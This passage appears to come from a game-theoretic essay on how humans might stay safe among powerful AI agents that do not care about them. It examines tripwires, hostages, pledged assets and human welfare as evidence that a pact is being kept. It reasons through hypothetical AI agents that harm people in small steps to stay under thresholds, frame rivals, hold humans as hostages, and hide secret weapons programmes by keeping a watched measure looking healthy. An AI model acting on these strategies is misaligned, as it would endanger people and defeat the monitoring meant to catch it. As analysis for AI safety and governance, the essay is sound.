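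These surveys measure what citizens say about imagined wars, and a government may act without their support. Some of the evidence also favours the tripwire. In an experiment by Michael Tomz that Reiter and Poast describe, people disapproved more of a president who threatened an invader and then backed down if 20 Americans had died in the first fighting. A University of Chicago dissertation, *Conventional Tripwire Deterrence* (2018), argues that even a small force makes it hard for a defender to back down because of nationalism, which it treats as universal among states. If that is right, it gives little reason to expect a tripwire to work for A and B, since AI agents may have nothing like nationalism.

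Blankenship and Lin-Greenberg studied what reassures allies in a 2022 article, *Trivial Tripwires?*. *Reassurance and Deterrence in Asia*, a commentary on that article, describes reassurance in their account as a product of both resolve and capability, so a force that shows willingness to fight but can do little gives an ally only part of what it wants. In *Rethinking Reassurance*, a 2018 post about a proposed American base in Poland, Blankenship and Lin-Greenberg had recommended unmanned weapons and offshore forces instead of vulnerable ground troops.

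Evidence on where forces are stationed goes against the offshore part of that advice. Gartzke and Kagotani (2017), in *Being There*, used data since the Second World War and found that deterrence failed more often for American allies when more of America's military strength was near their territory but not on it, while strength on the ally's own soil was associated with better deterrence. But the United States chooses where to put its forces, so the pattern may partly reflect where it expected trouble.

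Together, these studies suggest that B would protect humans better by keeping forces near them that could stop or slow A than by promising revenge. But such forces would be expensive, and B would need a reason to pay for them.

### A promise made by an agent that does not care

Most parts of a tripwire have counterparts in the case of A and B. The event is some harm to humans, B or its sensors observe it, and B responds by attacking A or cutting it off from something it needs. But the analogy gives no reason to believe that B would respond. Soldiers' deaths commit a state to respond because its people grieve for them or want revenge, or because its leaders fear for its reputation. B does not grieve for humans, and by default nobody thinks less of it for ignoring their deaths, so it would have to commit itself to responding before the harm occurs.

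Once the harm has occurred, both agents will want to renegotiate. Suppose that B would lose 20 units by responding and A would lose 50. Calling off the response spares them a combined loss of 70. B would drop the matter without compensation, and A would give up as much as 50 units to make sure that it did. The humans might object, but they have no part in the bargain. A can foresee this before it harms anyone, so B's promise to respond will not deter A unless B has given up control of the decision or arranged to suffer a heavy penalty for breaking the promise.

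One way is to make the response automatic. In 1959 Khrushchev told the American diplomat Averell Harriman that if the West sent tanks to Berlin, Soviet rockets would "fly automatically". Schelling regarded this partly as a performance. AI agents might be able to build what Khrushchev only described, and B could let A inspect the mechanism. A would still need to be sure that B had no hidden way to switch it off, which is difficult if agents are as opaque to one another as some researchers expect.

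B could instead give orders that no later order can cancel. Schelling cites a Norwegian directive of 1949 that told officers to mobilise after an armed attack whether or not the government ordered it, and to treat any order to stop as false. A Swiss order of 1940 told every soldier to regard news of surrender as enemy propaganda. B could set up a subordinate system with such instructions. The system would have to be strong enough to hurt A and independent enough to disobey B, so B would be creating another armed agent that it might later have reason to fear.

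Reputation could also give B a reason to keep its promise about humans. Schelling thought the main reason for many American commitments was that they depended on one another. If the United States gave up Berlin, the Soviets would stop believing its threats elsewhere. B could likewise announce that its promise about humans is as binding as its promises about its own territory. Breaking that promise would then damage B's credibility, which would raise *D* in the enforcement condition. But the damage depends on what other agents believe. If they regard promises about humans as a separate and less serious matter, B loses little. After the Berlin Wall went up, the United States argued that nobody had violated its essential rights, and B could make a similar excuse.

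B might even build its data centres in the middle of human cities, so that A could not bomb the people without also hitting B's property. A could still release a disease that killed the people and left the computers running, so this arrangement would protect humans only against weapons that also damage machines.

All of these methods concern what happens after A has done harm. An equally serious problem is that A and B could agree to dismantle the tripwire in peacetime, before any harm is done. This would break no promise between them and would rid both of a dangerous device, so they would keep it only if it served some purpose of their own.

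Schelling describes one such purpose in discussing India, which had no formal alliance with the United States. Any American commitment to protect India from China was mainly meant to restrain China and preserve other governments' confidence, with only incidental benefit to India. B might similarly treat harm to humans as a convenient line that A must not cross, because any agent willing to cross it openly is probably ready for a wider conflict. Schelling adds that the victim of an attack might prefer not to be fought over and may have little say. If B responded with weapons that devastated the land where humans lived, it could kill the people the tripwire was supposed to protect.

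### What should set it off?

Deaths would be a flawed trigger, though they seem the obvious one because people can count them. Around 60 million people die every year, so B would need to count only the deaths that A caused, and A would dispute the causes. Deaths also come late, and by the time B had counted enough of them, A might already hold the land and be stronger for it, which would make responding harder. A could also do enormous harm without killing anyone, for example by imprisoning people or preventing them from having children.

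Loss of territory resembles the Berlin trigger more closely. B could draw a boundary around the land where humans live and watch it from above, and an invasion might set off the response before most of the killing began. But land can also change hands peacefully. If B ignored all sales, A could get land by fraud or threats, but if B treated every sale as an attack, humans could not willingly sell land to A. The semi-coerced sales that Jefferson sought from the Cherokees would be hard to classify under any rule. A could also poison the air over human land without taking any of it.

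Loss of political control would often give the earliest warning, since an agent that ran the courts and the army could carry out the other harms later. It is also the hardest event to define. People might hand over one government function after another because A performed them well, and some might vote to do so. There would be no clear date on which people lost control, and A could always say that they had consented.

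B could respond to any of the three, which would leave A fewer ways around the tripwire but create more opportunities for error. B could also use a broad measure of human welfare, but that would raise the separate question of whether human welfare can reveal hidden breaches of the pact.

### Harming people slowly

If the threshold is fixed, A knows how much harm it can do without provoking a response from B. Suppose B will respond if A kills 10,000 people in a year. A can then safely kill 9,000 a year, or 900,000 over a century. B could close this loophole by counting every death since the pact began, but A could still cause harms that B does not count.

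Schelling calls the general problem "salami tactics". A child forbidden to go in the water first puts his feet in, then stands up, then wades a little deeper, and before long his parents are calling to him not to swim out of sight. States do much the same when they stop a convoy or fly over a border and call it an accident if anyone objects. If nobody objects, they go further next time. Most commitments do not operate below some threshold, because no country goes to war over a few drunken soldiers who wander across its border.

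Slow pressure can be even harder to answer than small attacks. Schelling points out that a landlord who wants a tenant to leave can turn off the water and electricity, and a blockade likewise hurts nobody on its first day. A might similarly raise the price of power or reduce food deliveries a little each year. B would have to decide which step amounted to an attack, when each looked much like the one before.

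B could try to deter this by leaving the threshold vague, much as the Eisenhower administration did with Quemoy, a small island held by the Chinese Nationalists. The administration announced that an attack there might or might not bring an American response, depending on whether it looked like part of an assault on Formosa, now usually called Taiwan. When the threshold is vague, the attacker can't be certain that any level of harm will go unanswered. But vagueness also gives the defender a loophole, which a defender that would rather not fight is likely to use. B does not care about humans at all, so it would have every reason to interpret its promise leniently.

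Schelling suggests that a country unable to set reliable tripwires might place an occasional "booby trap" at random. A simple calculation shows why this could work. Suppose A would gain 2 units from the whole seizure, would lose 50 if B responded, and divides the seizure into 100 equal steps. Each step gains A 0.02 units, so it is worth taking if the chance of a response is below 0.02/50, or 0.04%. If the chance is 0.02% at every step, A will take them all and run a total risk of about 2%. If the chance is 0.1%, the expected loss from each step is 0.05 units, which exceeds the gain, so A has no reason to begin.

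The difference is that chance, rather than B's judgement after the event, determines whether B responds to a small harm. But B would have to bind itself to fight a major war over something trivial, and it would be even more tempted to break that promise than a promise to avenge a massacre.

### False alarms

A more sensitive trigger is also more likely to fire by mistake. If it has a 1% chance of doing so each year, and the years are independent, the chance of at least one mistaken response in a century is

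1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63.

If two agents each keep such a trigger, and the triggers fail independently, the figure rises to about 87%. A single trigger would need a yearly error rate of about 0.1% to keep the risk over a century near 10%. Even a 10% risk may be too high when the response is a war between powerful agents.

B could require two detectors to agree before it responded. If each gave a false alarm in 1% of years and their errors were independent, both would do so in only 0.01% of years, and the risk of a joint false alarm over a century would fall to about 1%. But if each caught real harm 90% of the time, the pair would catch it only 81% of the time. Their errors might also be correlated, since both could misclassify a natural epidemic as an attack.

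False alarms weaken deterrence even before they cause a war. Schelling observes that a threat to shoot someone who takes another step works only if that person believes he will be safe if he stops. Let *f* be the chance that B responds although A has done nothing. Harming humans then adds only (*q* × *r* − *f*) × *L* to A's expected loss. If *q* × *r* is 0.05 and *L* is 50, a trigger with no false alarms adds 2.5, enough to deter A from harming humans for a gain of 2. If *f* is 0.01 over the same period, the added loss falls to 2, and A is no longer deterred. An agent that expects an attack whatever it does may also decide to strike first.

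### Proportionate responses and provocation

B could limit the damage from mistakes by responding in proportion to the harm. It might cut off some of A's electricity after a few deaths and attack only after many. B loses less by carrying out smaller punishments, so A has more reason to believe it would. A false alarm could also end with an apology rather than a war. Smaller punishments also let B respond to gradual harm as it happens.

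Schelling describes a case in which such pressure made an army withdraw. In June 1945, French troops refused to leave a part of northern Italy that their government wanted to annex. Rather than attack them, President Truman told de Gaulle that the French army would get no more American supplies until the troops left. The French depended completely on those supplies, though, and B might have nothing that A needs so badly.

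Small punishments may not deter A, because A will continue if a step gains it more than the expected penalty takes away. An analysis in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, describes a similar pattern in attacks by Iranian-backed militias on American forces during the war in Gaza. The attacks caused few deaths but continued, even though American airstrikes had stopped earlier ones. The militias were making a political point about a wider war, so the case shows only that a response that worked once may stop working when the attacker's reasons change.

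A tripwire also gives other agents a reason to harm humans. Suppose a third agent, C, wants A and B to fight. It could kill people and leave evidence that points to A. Without the tripwire, C would have had no reason to harm them. B could do the same if it wanted a pretext for attacking A, and so could a human faction that wanted A destroyed. Reiter and Poast note a related risk in alliances, where a protected country may behave more aggressively because it expects its protector to fight.

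If B responded only when it was sure that A had given the order, A could work through others. A participant in American war games told the broadcaster WGBH of a strong tradition that Soviet and American troops should never shoot at each other. Players therefore found it easier to imagine the Soviet side using East German troops against the Americans. A could likewise arm a weaker agent or some humans to do the killing.

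A stricter rule would hold A responsible for any harm that came from its territory. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, President Kennedy announced that the United States would treat any nuclear missile launched from Cuba against a country in the Western hemisphere as a Soviet attack. This gave the Soviets a reason to keep close control of the missiles, but it also meant that an unauthorised launch could have started a nuclear war. For A and B, a rule strict enough to stop A from hiding behind others would make C's forgery easier, because C would only have to make the harm appear to come from A's territory.

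### A tripwire for dominance

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang describe a form of deterrence between states that they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. If a state makes an aggressive bid to dominate the others through AI, its rivals sabotage the project by cyberattack or, if necessary, by attacking its data centres. The trigger is the bid for dominance, whether or not anyone has come to harm.

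Such a threat is much easier to believe than B's promise to avenge humans. A state that let a rival achieve dominance might lose its independence, so it has a strong reason of its own to respond, and so would an AI agent. In the enforcement condition, *D* is large without any special arrangement. But if A and B adopted this scheme, it would protect humans only when harming them was part of a bid for dominance.

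Critics of the proposal object that its trigger is unclear. Rivals would have to decide whether a larger data centre or an unusually good new model was ordinary progress or the start of a bid for dominance. A state could advance in steps too small to provoke a response, and its rivals could attack a harmless project by mistake. Rivals also could not wait for certainty, because a successful bid would leave them unable to respond. Mass killing is far easier to recognise, but a tripwire triggered only by mass killing would be too late to save those victims.

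## Humans as hostages, and pledges that do the same work

A tripwire depends on what B does after A breaks a promise. With a hostage, A acts beforehand by putting something it values within B's reach, so that B can punish a broken promise without starting a war.

### How a hostage supports a promise

In *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, Schelling (1980) asked how people can make agreements work when they do not trust one another and have no court to turn to. He suggested taking advice from the underworld and from ancient despotisms. The ancients exchanged hostages, drank wine from the same glass to show it wasn't poisoned, and met in public places so that neither side could massacre the other. They also exchanged spies, so that each side had information it could believe.

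Schelling thought that nuclear deterrence was an exchange of hostages on a much larger scale. Rulers once had to hand their hostages over, but long-range missiles let each superpower hold the other's people at risk while they stayed at home. As long as each side could still destroy the other after being attacked, the two had an unwritten agreement not to attack, guaranteed by the risk to both populations.

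Raub (2009), in *Commitments by Hostage Posting*, gives a simple model. One person must decide whether to trust another, who earns *R* by honouring the trust and a larger amount, *T*, by abusing it. Without a hostage, he would abuse it, so nobody trusts him. Now suppose he can first hand over a hostage that is worth *K* to him and that he loses if he cheats. He will keep his word if

*K* > *T* − *R*.

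If a party gains 10 from honesty and 14 from cheating, a hostage it values at more than 4 is enough to keep it honest, provided that cheating means losing the hostage. Both sides then gain from the arrangement, so that party has a reason to offer the hostage voluntarily.

A hostage's value to its holder also matters. *Credible Commitments* (Williamson, 1983) studied how trading partners can use hostages to safeguard their relationship. According to Raub, Williamson's later work distinguished a hostage's value to the giver from its value to the holder, and warned of an "expropriation hazard", the risk that the holder will not return it.

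In *The Hostage Problem*, Friedman explains the hazard with a sale of rice. The seller worries that the buyer will refuse the delivery, so the buyer pays a deposit. But the seller can then keep the deposit and sell the rice to someone else. If the buyer leaves his eldest son instead, the seller gains nothing by keeping the boy, while the buyer badly wants him back. A good hostage is therefore valuable to the giver but of little use to the holder. Raub's modern example is an employee who buys a house near a new job. Leaving the job early would mean moving again, but the employer has no use for his house.

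### King Stephen and the boy William

In the twelfth century, Stephen and Matilda fought a civil war over the English crown, and John Marshal held Newbury Castle for Matilda. Friedman retells a story about the castle from *The History of William Marshal*, a biography of John's son. After Stephen attacked the castle and failed to take it, John offered to surrender if no relieving army came within three days. Stephen agreed on condition that John hand over his second son, William, as a hostage, and then took his army elsewhere.

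John used the time to bring in supplies and hire troops. When Stephen returned and threatened to kill the boy, John replied that he still had William's brother, and the hammer and anvil to forge more sons. Stephen had come to like William and could not bring himself to kill him. William eventually went home, probably after the two sides made peace, and many years later he governed England as regent.

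In Friedman's view, Stephen overestimated how much John valued his son. In Raub's terms, *K* was smaller than the gain from cheating. Friedman also points out that once John had cheated, Stephen had nothing to gain by killing William. John might have kept his word if Stephen had been a man who carried out threats even when they no longer served a purpose. John's words come from William's biographer and may be embellished. If John did say them, he may have meant them, or he may have loved his son and guessed that Stephen would relent. Either way, he benefited from sounding indifferent.

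### Using humans as security

None of these writers applies the theory to humans living among AI agents, so the following steps are inferences from it.

Suppose A promises not to attack B and offers the humans in its territory as security. If A does not care about them, *K* is zero, because B could kill them all and A would lose nothing except any useful work they did. The humans also can't secure a promise by A to treat humans well, because the penalty for breaking it would be that B harms them too.

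Humans can therefore serve as hostages only if at least one powerful agent values them. Suppose agent A values humans but agent B doesn't. B can then rely more on A's promises, because B can hurt people A wants to protect. But those promises are about how A will treat B. The danger to humans comes from B, which hasn't promised anything or put anything at stake.

A's concern for humans also gives B a reason to threaten them. If A would give up as much as 50 units to keep them safe, B can demand nearly that much for leaving them alone. B would gain nothing from the threat if A were indifferent to them. If A ever refuses such a demand, B may have to kill some people so that A believes the next threat.

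Being a hostage could still save people whom B would otherwise have killed. If B would gain 2 units by killing them for their land, but A will pay 5 to keep them alive, B gains more by sparing them. They then live under B's threat for as long as A can pay. Whether A's concern makes people safer therefore depends on what B would have done without it. If B had no interest in human land, A's concern puts people in danger they would not otherwise have faced.

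A could try to escape the threat by giving John Marshal's answer. To convince B that it did not care about humans, A might have to let B kill some of them without reacting, and it could not openly protect the others. Agents that care about humans would then have a reason to hide it, and humans would find it harder to tell which agents were on their side.

The Cold War is closer to a case in which A and B each care about the humans in their own territory but not about those in the other's. Each population would then guarantee its own guardian's promise, and the agents might keep the peace to protect their humans. But this would work only if the humans stayed exposed to attack. Schelling quotes the strategist Bernard Brodie, who thought deterrence might create a need for "super-dirty bombs", since each side has to fear the few weapons that survive a first strike. By the same logic, if A built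 shelters for its humans or vaccinated them against engineered diseases, B would have less of a hold over A and less reason to trust it. Schelling notes that the implications for civil defence also depend on other dangers, such as limited wars and mischief by third parties. Humans left unprotected for the sake of the pact would face these dangers too.

### Protecting humans to show good faith

A might instead protect humans to show that it keeps its word, without putting them in anyone's power. *The Giving of Hostages* (2016), which criticises recent uses of the word "hostage", describes people being given as "emissaries of trust" to build confidence. Raub likewise separates the binding effect of a hostage from what it reveals about the giver. An employee who buys a house near his new job probably does not expect a better offer elsewhere, because the purchase would be an expensive mistake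 if he did. The employer can infer this only because a disloyal employee would lose more by buying than a loyal one.

The same requirement would apply to A. Suppose A would gain 10 units from B's trust and lose 3 by leaving humans alone. A would then spare them whether it was peaceful or planning to betray B later, so B could not tell which. Now suppose an agent preparing for war needs the humans' land for its weapons and would lose 12 units by sparing them. Only a peaceful agent would then spare them, so B could tell the two apart. B therefore learns the most from seeing A protect humans when they live on something an aggressor would want soon.

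If humans serve as hostages for A's promises to B, B must be able to hurt them, and anything A does to make them safer weakens the arrangement. A can instead protect humans to show B good faith. Making them safer then doesn't weaken the signal, and B gains nothing by threatening them. But A has this reason to protect them only while it wants B's trust and has no easier way to earn it.

### Pledging assets instead of people

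An agent that is indifferent to humans still values its own property. One could therefore ask each agent to deposit computing power, territory or other assets, which would pass to its rivals if the humans in its care came to harm. This idea extends the hostage theory, and none of the writers above proposes it for AI.

The amounts need not be large. In the earlier example, where A would gain 2 units and its rivals had a 0.8 chance of detecting the harm, A had to stand to lose more than 62.5 units from a response it thought unlikely. A deposit of more than 2.5 units would be enough if A instead lost it automatically whenever rivals detected the harm, because the rivals would only have to keep what they already held.

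The first difficulty is who should hold the deposit. If B holds it, B is tempted to keep it, like the rice seller, because almost any agent can use computing power and land. That makes them much more like money than like an eldest son. If A keeps its own deposit, B has to seize it after a breach, so the arrangement is just a threat of attack.

A and B might each hold a deposit from the other, as rulers once exchanged their children as hostages. This worked with children because each parent wanted their own child back, but it fails with interchangeable assets. Suppose A and B each deposit 10 units of computing power with the other. If A cheats, it loses its own 10 units but can keep B's 10, so it has no net loss. Each deposit would have to be worth more to its owner than to the holder. For A's deposit, chips that run only A's software might meet this condition.

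Information might qualify too. Raub quotes a case from Schelling in which a kidnapper wants to release his victim but is afraid that the victim will go to the police. The victim can solve the problem by confessing to something that would expose him to blackmail. A could similarly give B a secret that would damage A's standing with other agents if B published it. But the kidnapper has no reason to reveal the secret as long as the victim keeps quiet, whereas B is A's rival and might gain from anything that weakened A. Rivals would therefore have few pledges that are valuable to the giver but worthless to the holder.

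A third agent, C, could hold both deposits, but C could then keep them or sell its verdict to the higher bidder.

Someone must also judge whether a breach has occurred. *Commitment and credibility in multipolar AI scenarios* suggests that agents of similar ability could jointly build an arbitrator with far more computing power than any of them, watching one another during construction so that none could secretly bias it. According to the post, even a much more capable system would probably find it hard to judge whether an agent's promises were sincere, much as people still largely fail to understand a worm's nervous system of 302 neurons. The arbitrator would therefore have to rely partly on an agent's history and on small inconsistencies in its behaviour.

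Establishing who killed a group of people might be easier than judging sincerity, because killings leave physical traces. But the arbitrator would have to grow as the agents grew, and the agents would support it only while the agreements it made possible were worth more to them than the resources it used. Agents indifferent to humans would have no obvious reason to support investigations of human deaths.

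The post also describes a less demanding method. If A and C distrust each other but both trust B, they can use B to verify their agreements. As agents accumulated such ties, they might form a network that could check promises without a central arbitrator. However, B might have a stake in a dispute over a forfeited deposit, because it could be one of the rivals entitled to a share.

### When the deposit becomes a prize

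An agent that receives a rival's forfeited deposit gains from a false accusation, and may gain more reliably by harming the humans itself. Suppose B can secretly kill people in A's care at a cost of 1 unit, and that A and B have each pledged assets worth *K*. The judge blames A half the time, catches B a fifth of the time, and otherwise reaches no verdict. B expects to gain 0.5*K* from A's deposit and lose 0.2*K* of its own, so it profits from the killing whenever 0.3*K* exceeds 1. If *K* is 10, B gains 2 units on average. Larger deposits therefore increase B's incentive to kill the humans as well as A's incentive to protect them.

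An agent that framed A under a tripwire could hope only for a war between A and someone else, but under this scheme it would also collect a payment.

The agents could remove the payment by agreeing to destroy forfeited assets. In the example, B would then expect only a loss from the killing, unless weakening A was worth enough to B in itself. But the other agents would also have less reason to prove a genuine breach. They could instead preserve some of the assets' value by giving them to an agent that had no part in the accusation, though that agent might secretly pay someone else to make it.

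Honest mistakes weaken a pledge just as false alarms weaken a tripwire. A larger deposit can make up for this, but it also makes the pact less attractive to join. If A has a 0.3 chance of losing its deposit when it harms nobody and a 0.8 chance when it does, the deposit must be worth more than 4 units to outweigh a gain of 2. Even an innocent A would then expect to lose at least 1.2 units, so it would join only if the pact was worth more than that to it. In Raub's extended model, too, a hostage that the giver can lose through bad luck must not be too valuable, or nobody will offer it.

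As with a tripwire, A and B could also agree in peacetime to abolish the scheme and take back their deposits, so the scheme will last only if some agent wants it for its own reasons.

### Would one caring agent be enough?

An agent that cared about humans could demand deposits from the other agents, refuse to abolish the scheme and pay for the judge. People disagree about whether one such agent would be enough.

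In *AI Survival Stories*, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2025) reply to the philosopher Leonard Dung, who proposed that humanity might survive in a world of many superhuman AIs if some were aligned with human values and could restrain the rest. They accept this as another way humanity could survive. In their simplest model, the AIs bargain instead of fighting, and the aligned ones receive a share of resources roughly equal to their share of the AI population, which humanity survives on. For anyone averse to risk, this is better than relying on a single AI being aligned.

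They also give three reasons for caution. The AIs might fight after all, misaligned AIs might find it easy to destroy humanity even if aligned ones exist, and aligned AIs might be less capable, which would weaken their bargaining position. The second possibility is especially serious for hostages and pledges, because an agent that cares about humans may be able to defend itself but not them.

Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry*, reaches a less hopeful conclusion. In one part of his model, several AIs care about humans to different degrees, and each decides how much of its resources to give them. A gift from one AI also benefits the others, because they too want humans to do well. Care for humans is therefore a public good, and each AI would prefer that another provide it.

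In the model, AI *i* puts weight α*ᵢ* on human welfare and the remaining weight, 1 − α*ᵢ*, on its own goal. Each unit of resources it keeps produces κ units of that goal. If humans already have a share *X* of resources and would gain *u′*(*X*) from a little more, the AI is willing to give more only while

α*ᵢ* × *u′*(*X*) ≥ (1 − α*ᵢ*) × κ.

Because *X* is the same for all the AIs, those that care less stop giving first. Mohseni shows that in equilibrium, an AI gives something only if every AI that cares more gives everything it has.

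For example, suppose giving humans another unit costs 1, and A always values their receiving it 1.5 times as much as C does. A gives until one more unit is worth exactly 1 to it. That unit is worth only about 0.67 to C, so C gives nothing, even though it cares. Together they value the next unit at about 1.67, more than it costs, but neither will provide it.

The problem gets worse over time if AIs grow in proportion to what they keep. Suppose A and C start with equal resources, which would grow by 10% a year if they gave nothing away. C keeps everything, while A gives half its growth to humans. After 50 years, A owns about 9% of their combined resources, and the human share of yearly growth has fallen from 25% to about 4.5%.

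Those numbers are illustrative, but Mohseni proves a more general result. Let *x*ₕ be the share of resources that would leave humans as well off as they were before AI. If even one AI with some resources has an α no higher than κ/(κ + *u′*(*x*ₕ)), the human share eventually falls to *x*ₕ or lower. If κ is nine times *u′*(*x*ₕ), every AI with resources needs an α above 0.9 to avoid this. However, if all the AIs care equally, they can settle on each giving the same fraction of its resources, so that none outgrows the others and the human share does not fall.

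Mohseni concludes that a single well-aligned AI is not enough, contrary to what he takes Cappelen and colleagues to suggest. But they ask whether humanity survives, while he asks whether people stay better off than they were before AI. Humans could fall back to their old standard of living and still survive, though his result also allows them to fall below it. He holds total output constant, so a smaller human share means a smaller amount. In the illustration with A and C, the economy grows, so humans receive about eleven times as much per year at the end as at the beginning, even though their share shrinks.

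Mohseni's result is about gifts, but if it is right, it suggests that the same reluctance would affect punishment. Suppose three agents would each lose 4 units if a rival harmed humans, and any one of them could punish the rival by giving up 6. Punishment would be worthwhile for the group, which would otherwise lose 12, but not for any agent acting alone. A pledge might be more useful to these agents than to agents indifferent to humans. Agents that cared about humans would want one another to contribute, so they could each deposit assets and forfeit them if they failed to pay their share. They would have a reason to keep the scheme going, and payments are easier to verify than the cause of a death. An agent that did not care about humans at all would stay out and outgrow the others, unless they could penalize it enough for staying out.

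## Human welfare as evidence that the pact is being kept

Threats and deposits achieve nothing if nobody learns that A has broken its word. A pact not to attack would probably also limit preparations for an attack, and an agent could secretly break those limits by building weapons underground or planting flaws in a rival's software. B can see what happens to the people around A's factories and data centres even though it cannot see A's plans, because those people live in the open and large changes in their health or numbers are hard to hide.

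B could therefore treat the condition of humans as evidence about the whole pact. If A began a secret arms programme, it might divert electricity and water from nearby towns, or clear people off land it wanted for bunkers. B would notice the suffering, suspect a breach and respond to protect itself. It would not need to care about humans or to have made a special promise to protect them. Since B already wants to catch A preparing for war, *D* in the enforcement condition is large from the start. The idea comes from economic work on how firms police secret agreements, and applying any of it to humans and AI agents is an inference.

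### Indicators and inspectors

Humans could supply this evidence as indicators or as inspectors. People serving as indicators would only have to live their lives while the agents watched how they fared, as miners once watched canaries for signs of gas. Indicators would not need to understand the danger. Inspectors would look for breaches themselves, perhaps by visiting A's data centres and reading its records, and report what they found to B.

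Human inspectors may lack the skill to check AI software. In the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It*, Yudkowsky and Soares call it extremely unlikely that humans could tell a trustworthy AI design from one that would cheat them. If they are right, a human report on A's software would be of little use to B, though people could still do simpler checks, such as counting the lorries entering a tunnel. A could also bribe or threaten inspectors within its reach. And inspection, like any useful job, would protect humans only until a machine did it better.

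Humans need no skill to serve as indicators of whether the pact is being kept, but they must stay exposed to the effects of a breach. If people had their own power stations and underground farms, A could take over the surrounding country without visibly affecting them, and B would learn nothing by watching them. As with hostages, anything that makes humans safer by other means weakens the link between their safety and the agents' security. Some breaches, such as hiding a flaw in B's software, would not affect humans at all.

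### Punishing on a noisy signal

Cartels face a similar problem. *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information* (Green and Porter, 1984) models firms that agree to restrict output to keep the price high. Each firm could produce more without its rivals observing it. All the firms see the market price, but it falls both when one of them overproduces and when customers happen to buy less. Economists call this imperfect public monitoring because all the players see the same signal, which is only loosely related to what any of them did.

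The firms in the model choose a trigger price, and when the market price drops below it, they all return to ordinary competition for a fixed time before resuming the agreement. A firm that overproduces earns more today but makes such a price war more likely, and the agreement holds if the added risk outweighs the gain. In one of Green and Porter's illustrations, the price has a 2.5% chance of dropping below the trigger in any normal week even when every firm keeps to the agreement. A price war then breaks out about once a year and lasts ten weeks, so the firms spend about a fifth of their time in price wars. Green and Porter report that these figures are close to Porter's estimates for the American rail freight industry of the 1880s.

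In this equilibrium no firm ever cheats, and every firm knows it, so they infer from a low price only that demand was weak. They fight the price war anyway, Green and Porter explain, because cheating would become profitable if low prices had no consequences. Similarly, the agents could agree to suspend their cooperation for a while after any serious harm to humans, whoever is to blame, so B would not have to believe that A was guilty. They might accept this if suspension meant losing some trade, but probably not if it meant war.

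A signal of this kind deters cheating only if cheating changes its probability. Let *p*₁ be the chance of visible harm to humans in a period when A breaks the pact, and *p*₀ the chance when A keeps it. If a breach gains A an amount *G*, and the response to visible harm costs it *L*, A has no reason to cheat when

(*p*₁ − *p*₀) × *L* > *G*.

With *p*₁ at 60% and *p*₀ at 2%, a loss of about 17 units is enough to deter a breach worth 10. If *p*₁ is only 3%, the loss has to exceed 1,000.

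When there are more than two agents, the signal should also reveal who cheated. *The Folk Theorem with Imperfect Public Information* (Fudenberg, Levine and Maskin, 1994) extends the folk theorem to players who see only a noisy public outcome. Its central condition is that deviations by different players must produce different probabilities of public outcomes. Human welfare could easily fail this test. If A and C draw on the same river, and a secret project by either would leave the same towns short of water, B cannot tell from the shortage which to punish. The agents could avoid this by making each answerable for a separate population, although a rival could then frame an agent by attacking the people in its care.

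The agents could instead punish everyone, as Green and Porter's firms do, but this works badly in large groups. Sugaya and Wolitzky (2026), in *Repeated Games with Many Players*, study games in which each player's conduct includes random error. They find that, for a given level of patience, the information needed to sustain cooperation grows in proportion to the number of players. They regard collective punishment as practically impossible in a large group because it demands so much patience.

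Harm to humans is weaker evidence of cheating when there are more agents. Suppose an honest agent accidentally causes visible harm in 2% of periods, and a cheating agent causes it in 60%. With two agents, a single cheater raises the chance of visible harm in a given period from 4% to 61%. With 100 agents, a single cheater raises it only from 87% to 95%, because accidents alone already cause harm in most periods.

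Sugaya and Wolitzky cite the federation of Quebec maple syrup producers, which has more than 7,000 members, as an example of a large cartel that works. The federation monitors each member's sales instead of relying on the fear of a price war. Producers who break the rules can have their sugar shacks searched, be fined and eventually lose their farms. Sugaya and Wolitzky also show that auditing players at random comes close to the best possible use of limited information. The equivalent for AI agents would be to check a few human settlements at random and punish only the agent responsible for any harm found there.

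### How much harm to humans would reveal

Unlike the firms in Green and Porter's model, B does not know that A is complying and has to estimate the chance that it is not. As an illustration, let B start with a 5% suspicion of a hidden breach. Visible harm to humans occurs in 60% of periods with a breach and in 2% of periods without one. If B sees harm, Bayes' rule gives the new chance of a breach as

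(0.05 × 0.60) / (0.05 × 0.60 + 0.95 × 0.02) ≈ 0.61.

A single observation of harm to humans raises B's suspicion that the pact is being broken from 5% to 61%, while seeing no harm lowers it from 5% to about 2%. B therefore learns something from watching humans in either case.

But A may know that B is watching. If a cheating agent takes care to spare humans, so that visible harm occurs in only 3% of breaches, the same observation raises B's suspicion only to about 7%, and seeing no harm leaves it almost unchanged. The table gives these two cases and two others, all starting from a suspicion of 5%.

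| Harm when A cheats | Harm when A complies | B's suspicion after seeing harm | B's suspicion after seeing none |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2% | 61% | 2.1% |
| 3% | 2% | 7.3% | 4.95% |
| 1% | 2% | 2.6% | 5.05% |
| 3% | 0.1% | 61% | 4.9% |

If cheats are more careful with humans than honest agents are, as in the row with harm in 1% of breaches, harm is weak evidence that an agent is keeping the pact. An agent with a spotless record would look slightly more suspicious than one with an occasional accident.

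The bottom row shows a more hopeful case. Honest agents also want to avoid suspicion, so they might prevent accidents too. If they cut harm to 0.1% of periods, the signal regains its full strength, because harm is again thirty times more likely under a breach. This can last only if protecting humans is a much greater burden for a cheat than for an honest agent, and the same condition applies when A protects humans to show good faith.

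### A cheat that looks after people

Once A knows which measure B relies on, A will protect that measure. This is an example of what economists call Goodhart's law, that a measure tends to stop being a good one when people make it a target.

People could still live comfortably for years while the pact was failing, because A would spare them to avoid suspicion as it secretly prepared to attack B. But A would take this care only while it had plans to hide. Once it attacked B, it would have nothing left to conceal, and people would be living in a war zone.

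B would also adjust. If harm to humans were poor evidence of a breach, B would stop responding to it, cheats would stop taking care to avoid it, and it would become good evidence again. The rate of harm could settle somewhere in between. If B responds whenever it thinks a breach is at least 20% likely, harm is enough to trigger a response once it occurs in 9.5% of breaches. A cheat that understood this would keep harm to about that rate, compared with 60% if nobody were watching. If B responds only above 50%, the rate rises to 38%. Humans would therefore keep some protection even from agents that knew about the indicator, and they would have more if B responded at a lower probability of a breach.

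The protection would cover only what B measured. Measuring health would leave gaps, as counting deaths does, because A could keep people healthy while taking away their schools, courts and savings. B could use a broader measure, but it has no reason to collect information about parts of human life that a breach would not affect. Political freedom, for example, might matter enormously to people but provide no evidence about A's weapons.

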